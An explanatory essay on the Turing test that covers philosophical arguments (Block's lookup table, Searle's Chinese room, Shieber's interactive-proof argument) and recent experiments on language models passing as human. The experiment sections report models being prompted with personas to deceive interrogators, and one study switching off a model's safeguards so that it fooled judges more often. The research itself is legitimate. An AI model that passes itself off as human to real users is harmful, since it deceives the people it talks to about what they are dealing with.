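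The AI effect therefore covers two reactions. People sometimes withdraw credit from a machine merely because it is a machine, and sometimes learn, as McCarthy thought he had, that a task can be done without the ability they had associated with it. The second reaction is reasonable if the critic can say what was missing and would apply the same standard to a human.

The list of tasks that seem to need intelligence grows shorter, leaving only those that humans alone can still do. Polanyi dismissed chess in this way before any machine played it well. In Turing's sample dialogue, arithmetic could give the machine away. More recently, Jones and Bergen suggest in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) that interrogators may assume social intelligence is now the human trait hardest for machines to imitate.

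Conversation may be the next ability that people stop treating as a sign of intelligence once machines have it. Gonçalves asks who would have claimed, before language models mastered language, that learning and using it takes no intelligence. If this AI effect extended to the Turing test, a pass would no longer count in a machine's favour, but a failure would still count against it. Passing would then be treated as necessary but not sufficient for thinking.

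### Who has stated the requirement?

In 2020, Floridi and Chiriatti explicitly treated passing the Turing test as a requirement, calling the game a test only in a "necessary but insufficient" sense. They did not describe the test because they assumed their readers knew it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they must have had in mind a quite different test from the one it attributes to Turing.

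A few others come close to this view, though they do not all require the same thing. Holger Lyre, in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), holds that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence but may be necessary, because AI systems should be functionally and behaviourally equivalent to humans to count as cognitive. Halpern writes that a non-human thinker had better "make us see it, in our mind's eye, as a human being". He argues that people accept one another as thinkers on sight, so the concept of a thinking being is tied to human appearance. People may judge this way, but that does not show that they would be right to reject a thinker that looked and sounded strange. Halpern also says that Turing accepted this criterion, but Turing's 1950 paper contradicts that claim.

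The fullest argument is by Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They treat the ability to hold a human dialogue as a necessary condition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human intelligence. They then argue that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue, so no program can hold one, and AGI is impossible. They take from the Turing test the idea of judging intelligence by a machine's ability to mimic dialogue, but they do not use the test itself as the criterion.

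They give two reasons for the condition. The first is that definitions of intelligence that ignore humans are too broad. If intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, then a worm with 302 neurons is intelligent, because it manages to reproduce in a compost heap. The second is that almost any practical use of AGI depends on dialogue. The worm is a good objection to that definition, but a stricter definition need not mention conversation. Usefulness to people is a reason to want a machine that can talk, but a machine could be intelligent without being useful to people. Their further claim, that machines could never converse like humans, has not held up, since language models now pass the test that Jones and Bergen run.

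Landgrebe and Smith also write that people have seen convincing dialogue as a necessary criterion since the late 1940s, citing Turing's 1950 paper. This history is wrong, but it shows how a later requirement can gain authority when people attribute it to Turing.

Others have denied the requirement. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, two AGI researchers whom Landgrebe and Smith quote, wrote in 2007 that dialogue is "only a sufficient, but not a necessary criterion" for AGI. The first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, published in 2016, compares AI with human intelligence because human intelligence is versatile, but adds that "matching any human ability is only a sufficient condition, not a necessary one".

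Morgan (2018), in *Yesterday's tomorrow today*, doubts that this is coherent. The report also places intelligence on a spectrum that includes calculators, and Morgan writes that one might now infer that anything less able than a human is insufficient to be AI. The inference is invalid, because a system can fail to meet a sufficient condition for being AI and still be AI. It is easy to make, however, because once people use human ability as a benchmark, a system that falls short of it seems to have failed. This probably explains part of how human likeness became a requirement.

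Explicit statements of the requirement are rare, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many objections to the test make sense only if passing is necessary for intelligence. One is the charge of chauvinism, that the test would exclude intelligent creatures who do not share our way of life, refuse to take part in pretence or follow very different conventions of speech. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) similarly calls anthropocentrism, the practice of defining intelligence by resemblance to humans, the most serious deficiency of the test and of AI. The charge does not apply to Turing, who never said that only a good conversationalist can think, but it does apply to Lyre, Halpern, and Floridi and Chiriatti, who wrote between 2006 and 2020. These few texts cannot show how common the view was, and its critics may have done as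 much as its defenders to make it familiar.

### Thought, the label "human-level" and research goals

Disputes about human likeness often conflate three claims: that a thing must resemble humans to think, that it must resemble them to be called "human-level", and that imitating humans is a useful research goal.

Calling a machine "human-level" means comparing it with humans, almost by definition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the Turing test as a test of "human-level intelligence" and also reports that for Turing a machine could think without passing. These statements are consistent, because a machine may think without being at the human level. A machine could also be human-level without being mistaken for a person. If it matched people at every intellectual task but answered too quickly and admitted to being a machine, it would fail the test. Current definitions of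 general intelligence often refer to human performance because they too describe a human level of ability, but they need not make that level a condition of thought.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that humans are the paradigm case of thinking, as the metal bar in Paris was once the standard for the metre. If they are, the claim about thought gains some support, because humans would help to fix what the word "thinking" means. But things shorter than the bar still had a length, and choosing humans as the standard for thinking likewise does not imply that nothing else thinks.

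Whether passing the Turing test is a useful research goal has no bearing on whether a machine must be human-like to think, or on whether passing is enough to show that it thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of whether to aim for a machine that passes from the question of what to conclude about the mind of a machine that does. Some researchers reject the goal because it is too difficult, and others because it is too narrow. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that almost no research was aimed at passing the test. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades building a database of common-sense knowledge, called the test a "red herring" in 2001 and said that making a program human-like was not a useful goal.

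Halpern's essay shows how a judgement about progress towards one goal can become a judgement about whether machines think. He quotes the British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes, who wrote in 1992 that forty years had brought no tangible progress towards machine intelligence "in the sense that Turing had envisaged". A few paragraphs later, Halpern concludes that nothing from AI laboratories deserves the name "artificial intelligence". That follows from Wilkes's remark only if a machine must be intelligent in Turing's sense to be intelligent at all.

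## Does passing show that a machine thinks?

Turing gave his main reason for accepting a pass in his reply to Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written out of felt emotion. Turing pointed out that nobody can observe such feelings from outside. On the most extreme form of Jefferson's view, one can be sure that a machine thinks only by being that machine, and the same reasoning applies to other people. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Instead of arguing about it continually, Turing wrote, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

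Turing was asking for equal treatment. If conversation is reason enough to credit a stranger with thought, it should be reason enough to credit a machine. He added that examiners already play his game without the second player when they use a *viva voce*, or oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine says the phrase means a typical winter's day. Jefferson had dismissed the artificial signalling of emotion as "an easy contrivance". Turing thought this applied to a machine that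 plays a recording of a sonnet, but not to one that could defend its choice of words.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof from a machine that they would never demand from a neighbour. It is weaker against someone who has other evidence that the neighbour thinks. The philosopher Paul Schweizer argued in 1998 that we credit individual people with intelligence because we know what humanity has achieved, from languages to symphonies, and that machines would need a comparable record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is why we do it, and few people consider such achievements before deciding that a stranger can think. But a stranger also has the same kind of brain and much the same upbringing as the person judging, who knows from their own case that these go with thinking. We lack this evidence for a machine, so the same conversation may justify less confidence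 that it thinks than it would for a person.

### How much a conversation can probe

In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test by arguing that nothing could pass it without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He called this the quick-probe assumption. An interrogator who may ask about anything can test a wide range of abilities in a short time. One of Dennett's examples, borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Here "they" refers to the group, but if "advocated" is changed to "feared", "they" refers to the committee. Grammar does not settle which is meant, so a reader has to know something about committees, parades and violence.

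Language models now handle sentences like this, so that probe no longer exposes a machine. Dennett's argument depends on the interrogator being free to try other probes, so it does not support contests that restrict the topic, as the early Loebner Prize did.

Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that success at one game shows only one ability. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that conversation draws on several abilities, including memory, arithmetic, knowledge of the rules of games and some grasp of politics. It calls a machine that is startlingly good at the game and bad at everything else "inconceivable". Dennett needs only the weaker claim that nobody will ever build such a machine.

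Even some opponents of the test, such as French (1990) in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agree that a machine able to pass would necessarily be intelligent. French attacks the test for other reasons.

Shieber explains the remaining disagreement by comparing intelligence to a cold and to fluency in Italian. A child can fake a cold to get out of school, because the cold is a hidden cause and the coughing is only its effect. Nobody can fake fluency through an hour of perfect Italian conversation, because speaking that way is what fluency is. People who accept the test think intelligence is like fluency. Opponents of the test think it is like a cold, so they need a convincing case of something that shows all the outward signs of intelligence without being intelligent.

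### Block's lookup table

Block constructs such a case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He begins by strengthening the view he opposes. Human interrogators may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a stupid one because they are gullible, as ELIZA's users were. Block therefore drops the interrogator and supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without assuming what intelligence is. Because intelligent beings may be paralysed or pretend to be stupid, he also asks what a thing *could* say rather than what it tends to say. The resulting view is that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

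This view survives the usual objections to defining the mind by behaviour. A good enough actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any, so behaviour does not guarantee pain. But it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it. Block's machine is meant to show that this is possible.

Block imagines a large and clever team, with a very large grant, listing every sequence of English sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. The number of sequences is immense but finite, because English has a finite number of words and the time is limited. The team reads each sequence as a conversation in which two speakers take turns, and keeps only those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They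 record the remaining sequences on tape.

The machine that uses the tape is very simple. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is over.

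Block also describes a smaller version, a tree in which the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to everything the interrogator could say next, and so on. Suppose interrogators had only 1,000 remarks to choose from and three turns each. The programmers would write a thousand replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third. The tree would then contain every conversation the interrogators could have, so none of them could catch the machine out.

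The full machine likewise passes because it has a sensible reply stored for anything anyone could type within the hour, not by luck. A bigger tree would cover a longer test. If the interrogator asks it to talk nonsense, it can, because the programmers will have counted nonsense as a sensible reply to that request. It has no information about this week's news, but neither would an intelligent castaway, and the programmers could choose to simulate one.

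Block nevertheless concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. He compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems brilliant until one learns his method. A two-way radio also gives sensible replies without being intelligent, but it relays them from a person who has heard the questions. The programmers finish the table before the interrogator types a word, so the machine itself has the capacity to reply.

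One objection is that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of any computer belongs to its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce replies its makers had never thought of, and those would be its own. He adds that a table with no human author, created by a cosmic accident, would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only match strings. He thinks the table lacks "richness" of information processing. He admits that he cannot say much about what that richness is, but he doesn't think he has to, because one needs no theory of life to reject a definition that implies paper clips are alive.

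In their dictionary objection of 1956, Shannon and McCarthy had already imagined a machine that holds a ready-made answer to everything anyone could type. Like Block, they concluded that a definition of thinking must take account of how a machine arrives at its responses. Block added the details of the construction and the argument that even the best behavioural definition of intelligence cannot exclude such a machine.

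### Could the table be thinking?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who holds that it is logically impossible to pass without thinking can perhaps answer Block only by denying that his lookup table is logically possible or by saying that it thinks. The table is easy to describe without contradiction, so the first answer requires denying that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible, a principle philosophers still dispute. The encyclopedia treats the second answer more sympathetically. The table does process information, though inefficiently, and that, together with its behaviour, might justify attributing some degree of intelligence to it.

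McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives the most developed argument for taking this possibility seriously. He assumes that an ordinary program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, apart perhaps from conscious experience, and says that otherwise there would be little point in discussing whether a computer that passes is intelligent. The program reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs, replies and starts again. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often speed up such a loop by "unrolling" it, replacing repeated passes through a few instructions with one longer list that has the same effect.

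The conversation lasts an hour and the number of possible remarks is finite, so an automatic procedure could keep unrolling the program until it became Block's table, a gigantic list of the form "if the interrogator has said this, reply that". Each step leaves the behaviour unchanged, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which an intelligent program would become unintelligent. He concludes that nobody can dismiss the table out of hand.

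A series of small steps can still lead from one kind of thing to another, as a man can go bald one hair at a time. Here the change probably comes when stored answers replace calculations. Something has to do each calculation before its answer can be stored, so the unrolling has to work out Aunt Bertha's reaction to every possible remark in advance. If the model thinks, it does so during the unrolling. Someone who reads a square root from a printed table similarly relies on arithmetic that others did earlier. McDermott dismisses that comparison because it involves treating the part of the computer that looks up answers as a person and judging what that person understands. This is a fair complaint about some versions of the argument, but one can instead compare the whole system before and after unrolling, and the unrolled one does almost nothing while it talks.

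McDermott has shown that Block's verdict that the lookup table does not think is less obvious than the comparison with a toaster suggests. Block is probably still right about a table that people have filled in by hand. McDermott himself excludes such tables because he thinks they only transmit their authors' thoughts after a delay.

### The size of the table

Block himself raised the problem of size. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, then supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test uses about a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

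McDermott's estimate is much larger. He limits each of the interrogator's remarks to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and still gets more than 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than anything physicists can measure. For fifty exchanges, his 2013 draft gives about 10^17,500 nodes, or branching points in the tree, although multiplying his figures gives about 10^18,350. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his 2014 published version gives about 10^22,278.

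Block suggested shrinking the table by limiting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, and asking the machine to do only as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. He also imagined a hybrid with a few trees and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. McDermott shows what one such trick would save. If an interrogator says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, the table needs a separate tree for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, whereas a program that stores the name in memory needs only one. But savings of this size hardly matter against 10^17,500. McDermott argues that to shrink the table enough, programmers would have to solve the hard problems of meaning, knowledge and keeping track of a topic, and the result would no longer be a trivial program.

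Shieber uses the table's size to argue for the test. He borrows an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which a questioner asks random questions that someone without the claimed knowledge could answer only by luck. Each further question makes luck a less likely explanation. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and interrogators pick *k* of them at random. The probability that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of these is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Success in the sample is therefore very good evidence of a general ability to reply sensibly.

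A table can have that general ability only if it stores replies for a large part of all possible conversations. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each additional character doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits, a number that about 670 doublings exceed. A table as large as the universe would therefore fail after 670 characters, or about 140 words, which a person can say in less than a minute. Even if his estimate of the storage were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would fail within about 800 words. A table in an actual computer with a million gigabytes of storage would run out after about 53 characters. Covering only half of the conversations would extend the limit by a single character.

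The argument is weakest in assuming that conversations are chosen at random. Real interrogators tend to begin with greetings and questions about jobs or the weather, and a modest stock of replies can cover many of these. Shieber notes that interrogators can do better than random choice by adapting their questions to what they have seen in earlier tests. His result holds only if interrogators use their freedom to ask about anything instead of making small talk.

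Block had already argued that it didn't matter whether anyone could build his machine. His opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one imaginable exception refutes a claim of that kind. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

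Block and Shieber can both be right because they address claims of different strength. If Block's lookup table is conceivable and does not think, passing is not *logically* sufficient for thinking. On Copeland's reading, Turing never said it was. The table does not refute the weaker claim of *physical* sufficiency, that the laws of nature prevent anything from passing without thinking, because those laws also prevent the table from being built.

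### Other ways to pass without thinking

Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, not to have shown that the test is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that even if nobody can build Block's lookup table, someone might build a different machine that simulates intelligence without having any.

Block proposed a computer that would simulate a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body, another that would simulate the neurons, and a third that would simulate the psychological processes. None would necessarily need the enormous storage of a lookup table, because a longer conversation would only mean solving the same equations for longer. Block called these machines "arguably" unintelligent and said he lacked the space to make the full case. But a program that reproduces every step of a person's reasoning is a poor example of a machine that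 doesn't reason. Shieber reports that by 2002 Block thought he had gone too far in calling the machines arguably unintelligent.

The more serious threat to the test is a method that needs much less computation than thinking and is much smaller than the table. McDermott suspects that people who believe in such methods have seen a simple chatbot survive a short interview and vaguely suppose that a program ten times as long would survive an interview ten times as long. In 2013 he could say that no chatbot had come close to passing. Language models have since done far better, as the next section describes. They learned from very large amounts of text rather than following longer scripts, and they are far too small to be tables like Block's. We therefore cannot use the arithmetic that rules out the table to decide whether they think.

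No known law of nature rules out every method of this kind. Dennett's quick-probe assumption is, in effect, that no such method exists. This was reasonable when the only alternatives were ELIZA and a lookup table that could not be built, but it becomes harder to assess as machines get better at conversation by methods that nobody fully understands.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", is an objection that applies even to complex programs. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with stacks of Chinese writing and a set of instructions in English. As Lucast describes it, the instructions tell him how to match some symbols with others and which strings of symbols to hand out. He does not know that one batch of symbols is a story, another contains questions about it, and the symbols he hands out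 are the answers. With practice his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so he would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding any of the language.

Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since in his thought experiment he does everything a computer does and still does not understand Chinese. The instructions he follows could be any program, including the best possible model of a Chinese speaker's mind, so his argument does not depend on limited storage. If he is right, a digital computer could pass every test without its program giving it understanding.

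Most defenders of machine thought give what Searle called the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of the system and that any understanding would belong to the whole, including the instructions and the papers. Searle responded that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese. His critics reply that a second system would then be running in his head, and that his ignorance of Chinese would not show that this system lacked understanding. McDermott accuses Searle of picking one part of a computer, treating it as a person and asking what that person knows, a mistake he also finds in some arguments about the table.

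The scale of Searle's example affects how convincing it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a calculation by the physicist Frank Tipler, who assumed that the brain's information would fill 100 million books and that a person would have to consult them all within 100 seconds. Moving the books that fast would take the power of 300 million large nuclear power stations. This does not refute Searle, because he needs only a conceivable case, but people who picture a man with a few stacks of paper are picturing something that could never hold such a conversation.

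Block agrees with Searle that passing the test does not guarantee intelligence, but he thinks some systems of this kind would be intelligent. He also warns against trusting intuitions about them. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out to him that an observer the size of a molecule inside someone's brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it just as absurd to call this a mind.

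Another answer, the robot reply, accepts that the room lacks understanding and suggests connecting it to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some link to the things they stand for. Searle said this would only bring in more symbols. But if understanding does require contact with the world, passing the Turing test through typed conversation alone might not guarantee it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad therefore proposed a "Total Turing Test" in 1989, in which a robot has to respond to everything a person can respond to. He also thought that a machine would probably need a robot's abilities to converse successfully, in which case the typed test would already detect those abilities.

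The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Searle as someone who disputes whether a programmed computer could pass the test, rather than what passing would show. This classification is odd, because he grants that a computer could pass and denies that passing would show understanding. His argument bears directly on whether passing is sufficient for thinking, but it succeeds only if the system as a whole understands nothing, and his Chinese room example does not establish that.

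### A pass as evidence

In 1976 the philosopher James Moor made the more modest claim that a pass is good inductive evidence of thought, meaning that it makes thought likely but does not guarantee it. Neither Block's table nor Searle's room refutes this, because evidence can be good even when exceptions are conceivable. Moor also accepted that later evidence could outweigh a pass, such as the discovery that a person had been operating the machine by remote control.

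Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that a computer's success is better explained by its following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explains the success at least as well. Stalker's explanation competes with Moor's only if following a procedure excludes thinking, which is the question in dispute. More generally, Shieber doubts that anyone could rank "the machine is intelligent" against "the machine is looking up its replies in a table" without assuming the answer. But his own calculation of the table's size gives a reason to reject the table explanation that doesn't depend on any view of what intelligence is.

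The strength of the evidence depends on how people run the test and on the probabilities in the earlier Bayes example. A long conversation gives stronger evidence than a short one because the interrogator can return to earlier answers and check whether they are consistent. Block notes that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they were trying to find out what it could do.

The interrogator's skill matters for the same reason. An hour of small talk may test less than five minutes of well-chosen questions. Shieber adds that a transcript is weaker evidence for its readers than the game was for the interrogator, because readers cannot tell whether the interrogator kept to subjects the machine could handle. He calls this problem the "cooked demo". The human player's skill also matters, because the machine may beat a careless or dull player without doing much.

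Extra games rule out luck only if they are independent. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two tests at once and sends each interrogator's remarks to the other. Both interrogators have a human conversation, to which the program contributes nothing. Letting interrogators compare notes would also help to expose a table with one fixed reply at each point in a conversation, because two of them could type the same remarks and receive identical answers.

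The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that interrogators could give probabilities instead of verdicts, so that a judge who is 75 per cent sure counts differently from one who is certain. It also describes how later failures could outweigh a machine's long record of success, if the machine did much worse than chance in a series of short games against people who all used the same strategy to expose it.

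## How have current AI systems done in the test?

No machine had passed a carefully run version of the Turing test before 2025, so the question of what a pass would show was mostly hypothetical. Researchers have since reported passes by several large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. Others ran the test differently and found that interrogators identified the machine almost every time.

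### Jones and Bergen's games

The best-known cases of AI systems passing the test come from experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. They circulated their first results in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in the journal *PNAS*, includes those results and adds a set of longer games.

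For the five-minute games, they recruited 126 psychology students at their university and 158 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human player. Interrogators chatted with a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen, in messages of up to 300 characters. They then said which they thought was human, how sure they were and why. Across the 1,023 games, conversations had a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so a typical interrogator sent each player only about four.

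Jones and Bergen publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which stops researchers from picking the best-looking comparison afterwards. Their main hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance. Interrogators guessing at random would produce the same result, so the experiment also included ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from 1966. If interrogators could tell ELIZA from a human, they were not just guessing.

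The language models played under one of two sets of instructions. In the plain version, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona version added a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona because it had done best in a preliminary study of five sets of instructions and seven models.

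The pass rates, in per cent, were:

| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
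| GPT-4o, plain | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played the persona, interrogators chose it over a real person almost three times out of four. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B also passed with the persona, though less convincingly. Among the students, interrogators chose it in 45 per cent of 108 games, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. Failing to find a difference from 50 per cent in a sample of that size does not show that there is none. GPT-4.5's pass rate was clearly above 50 per cent in both groups, so its result does not have this weakness.

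GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 21 per cent without the persona, so a fair comparison with newer models uses the 36 per cent that GPT-4.5 scored without it. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4o with a persona passed for human in 77 per cent of conversations, although that was an easier game in which interrogators talked to one player at a time.

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted exactly 15 minutes, with 205 people from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators exchanged a median of 22 messages with each player, nearly three times as many as before. They caught ELIZA more often but still did no better than chance against the two language models. They picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, only marginally above one half, so these games do not firmly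 show that it seemed more human than the humans.

### What the interrogators relied on

Interrogators mostly made small talk. In 61 per cent of the five-minute games they asked about things like the players' day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that make up most of Turing's sample dialogue. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or casual wording (27 per cent), or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent), though many could give only a gut feeling.

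Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, but few did either. These tactics may have helped, or skilful interrogators may have been more likely to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because models learn from text full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

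Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a player to be human because the player did not know something "that any AI should know". The same reasoning would make Turing's player who gets a sum wrong seem human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the results, Bergen says that the models won by making human-like mistakes, and that this is not the mathematical and logical intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

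A perfect copy of an ordinary person would be judged the human in about half its games. GPT-4.5 was judged the human in 73 per cent, so interrogators did respond differently to it and to the real people, but they usually mistook which was which. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test measures how well a player matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from the interrogator's idea of a machine. They accept that one could call GPT-4.5's lead a failure of imitation, but reply that some real people would also seem more human than others. Turing's wording favours calling the result a pass, because he asked only how often the interrogator decides wrongly.

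### A stricter game, and a machine that failed it

The New Zealand man-woman games described earlier, in which interrogators were right 43 per cent of the time, were half of an experiment that also tested a machine. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) wanted to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. They ran 37 man-woman games and 37 games between a human and GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model. They scored the results by Copeland's standard, under which a machine passes only if interrogators are no better at identifying it than at telling the man from the woman.

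The players sat in one room and the interrogator in another, with a separate laptop for each player. After a practice session, the interrogator asked questions for as long as they liked, then stuck a note marked "computer" or "human" on each laptop and left the room. In 1952 Turing had said that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, so the experimenters kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the machine games.

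GPT-4-Turbo failed the test because interrogators identified it as the machine in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues concluded that earlier reports of AI systems passing the test were unsupported.

Copeland's standard is reasonable because a human player in the usual test only has to be honest, while the machine has to lie. Comparing the machine with a man who is also lying tests whether it deceives as well as a human does. But this standard does not explain why the two experiments had different results. GPT-4-Turbo would have failed under any scoring rule. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators were right only 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 and 41 per cent against GPT-5, both below the 43 per cent in the man-woman games. Those models would probably have passed by Copeland's standard too, although nobody ran man-woman games with the same interrogators to check.

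The time limit does not explain much either. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right in the New Zealand experiment, and GPT-5 passed in 15-minute games. The experimenters still criticise the five-minute limit for discouraging interrogators from looking further, because their games against the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average and only four of all 74 games ended within five minutes.

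The remaining possible explanations are the model, the participants and the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed. It was also told to play a student at the university who writes formally but makes frequent grammatical errors, uses no more than two sentences per answer and seldom asks a question, which is a style few students use in chat. Nobody has tested one model under both sets of instructions, so how much of the difference comes from the instructions is unknown. It could be large, since a persona alone raised GPT-4.5's pass rate from 36 to 73 per cent.

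### Six tasks and 72,191 judgements

In a larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested how well machines imitate people at things besides conversation. They collected answers to six tasks from 636 humans and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests in which 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges tried to tell whether an answer came from a human or an AI system.

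*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 preprint, reports results for six tasks. People and machines captioned pictures, gave the first word that another word brought to mind, held conversations, named the main colour of a picture, listed three things in a picture, or looked around a picture. For the last task, judges saw either recorded human eye movements or a program's prediction of them. Judges saw one answer at a time and decided whether a human or a machine had produced it, so a judge who could not tell would be right half the time.

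| Task | Human answers judged correctly (%) | AI answers judged correctly (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67 | 46 | 57 |
| Word association | 58 | 47 | 53 |
| Conversation | 66 | 47 | 57 |
| Main colour | 55 | 61 | 58 |
| Objects in a picture | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Eye movements | 63 | 50 | 57 |

The judges did only slightly better than guessing on every task. The eye-movement result is weak evidence about the machines, because people are bad at reading eye movements. When the experimenters laid one picture's eye movements over a different picture, judges were right only half the time.

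Zhang and colleagues call these tests "Turing-like" because most of the judges read a finished conversation between two speakers and could not ask questions. The researchers also ran a live version on a phone app, in which a judge questioned a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo side by side. Judges could barely tell machines from people in the finished conversations, but in the live version they identified the machine every time. Some asked personal questions, which the model answered badly, and it sometimes responded to an unsafe question by saying it was an AI program. Differences in the length and timing of replies may also have helped the judges.

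In another version of the live game, the human players tried to sound like the machine. Judges again made no mistakes, which fits Turing's remark that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly.

The researchers repeated the live game with LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, after switching off the safeguards that make such models refuse certain requests. The judges, who had previously identified the machine every time, now made mistakes in 188 games of up to eight exchanges, although they did better as the conversations grew longer. The earlier machine was therefore detected partly because its maker had made it refuse certain requests.

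Software sometimes judges better than people. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into two groups) on answers labelled "human" or "AI". The caption classifier correctly identified 72 per cent of the human captions and 83 per cent of the AI ones. Human judges had no such training, and when the researchers gave a caption classifier only as many examples as people saw in a training exercise, people did better. General-purpose chatbots can be poor judges. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports on a study for the technology site Digital Trends in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

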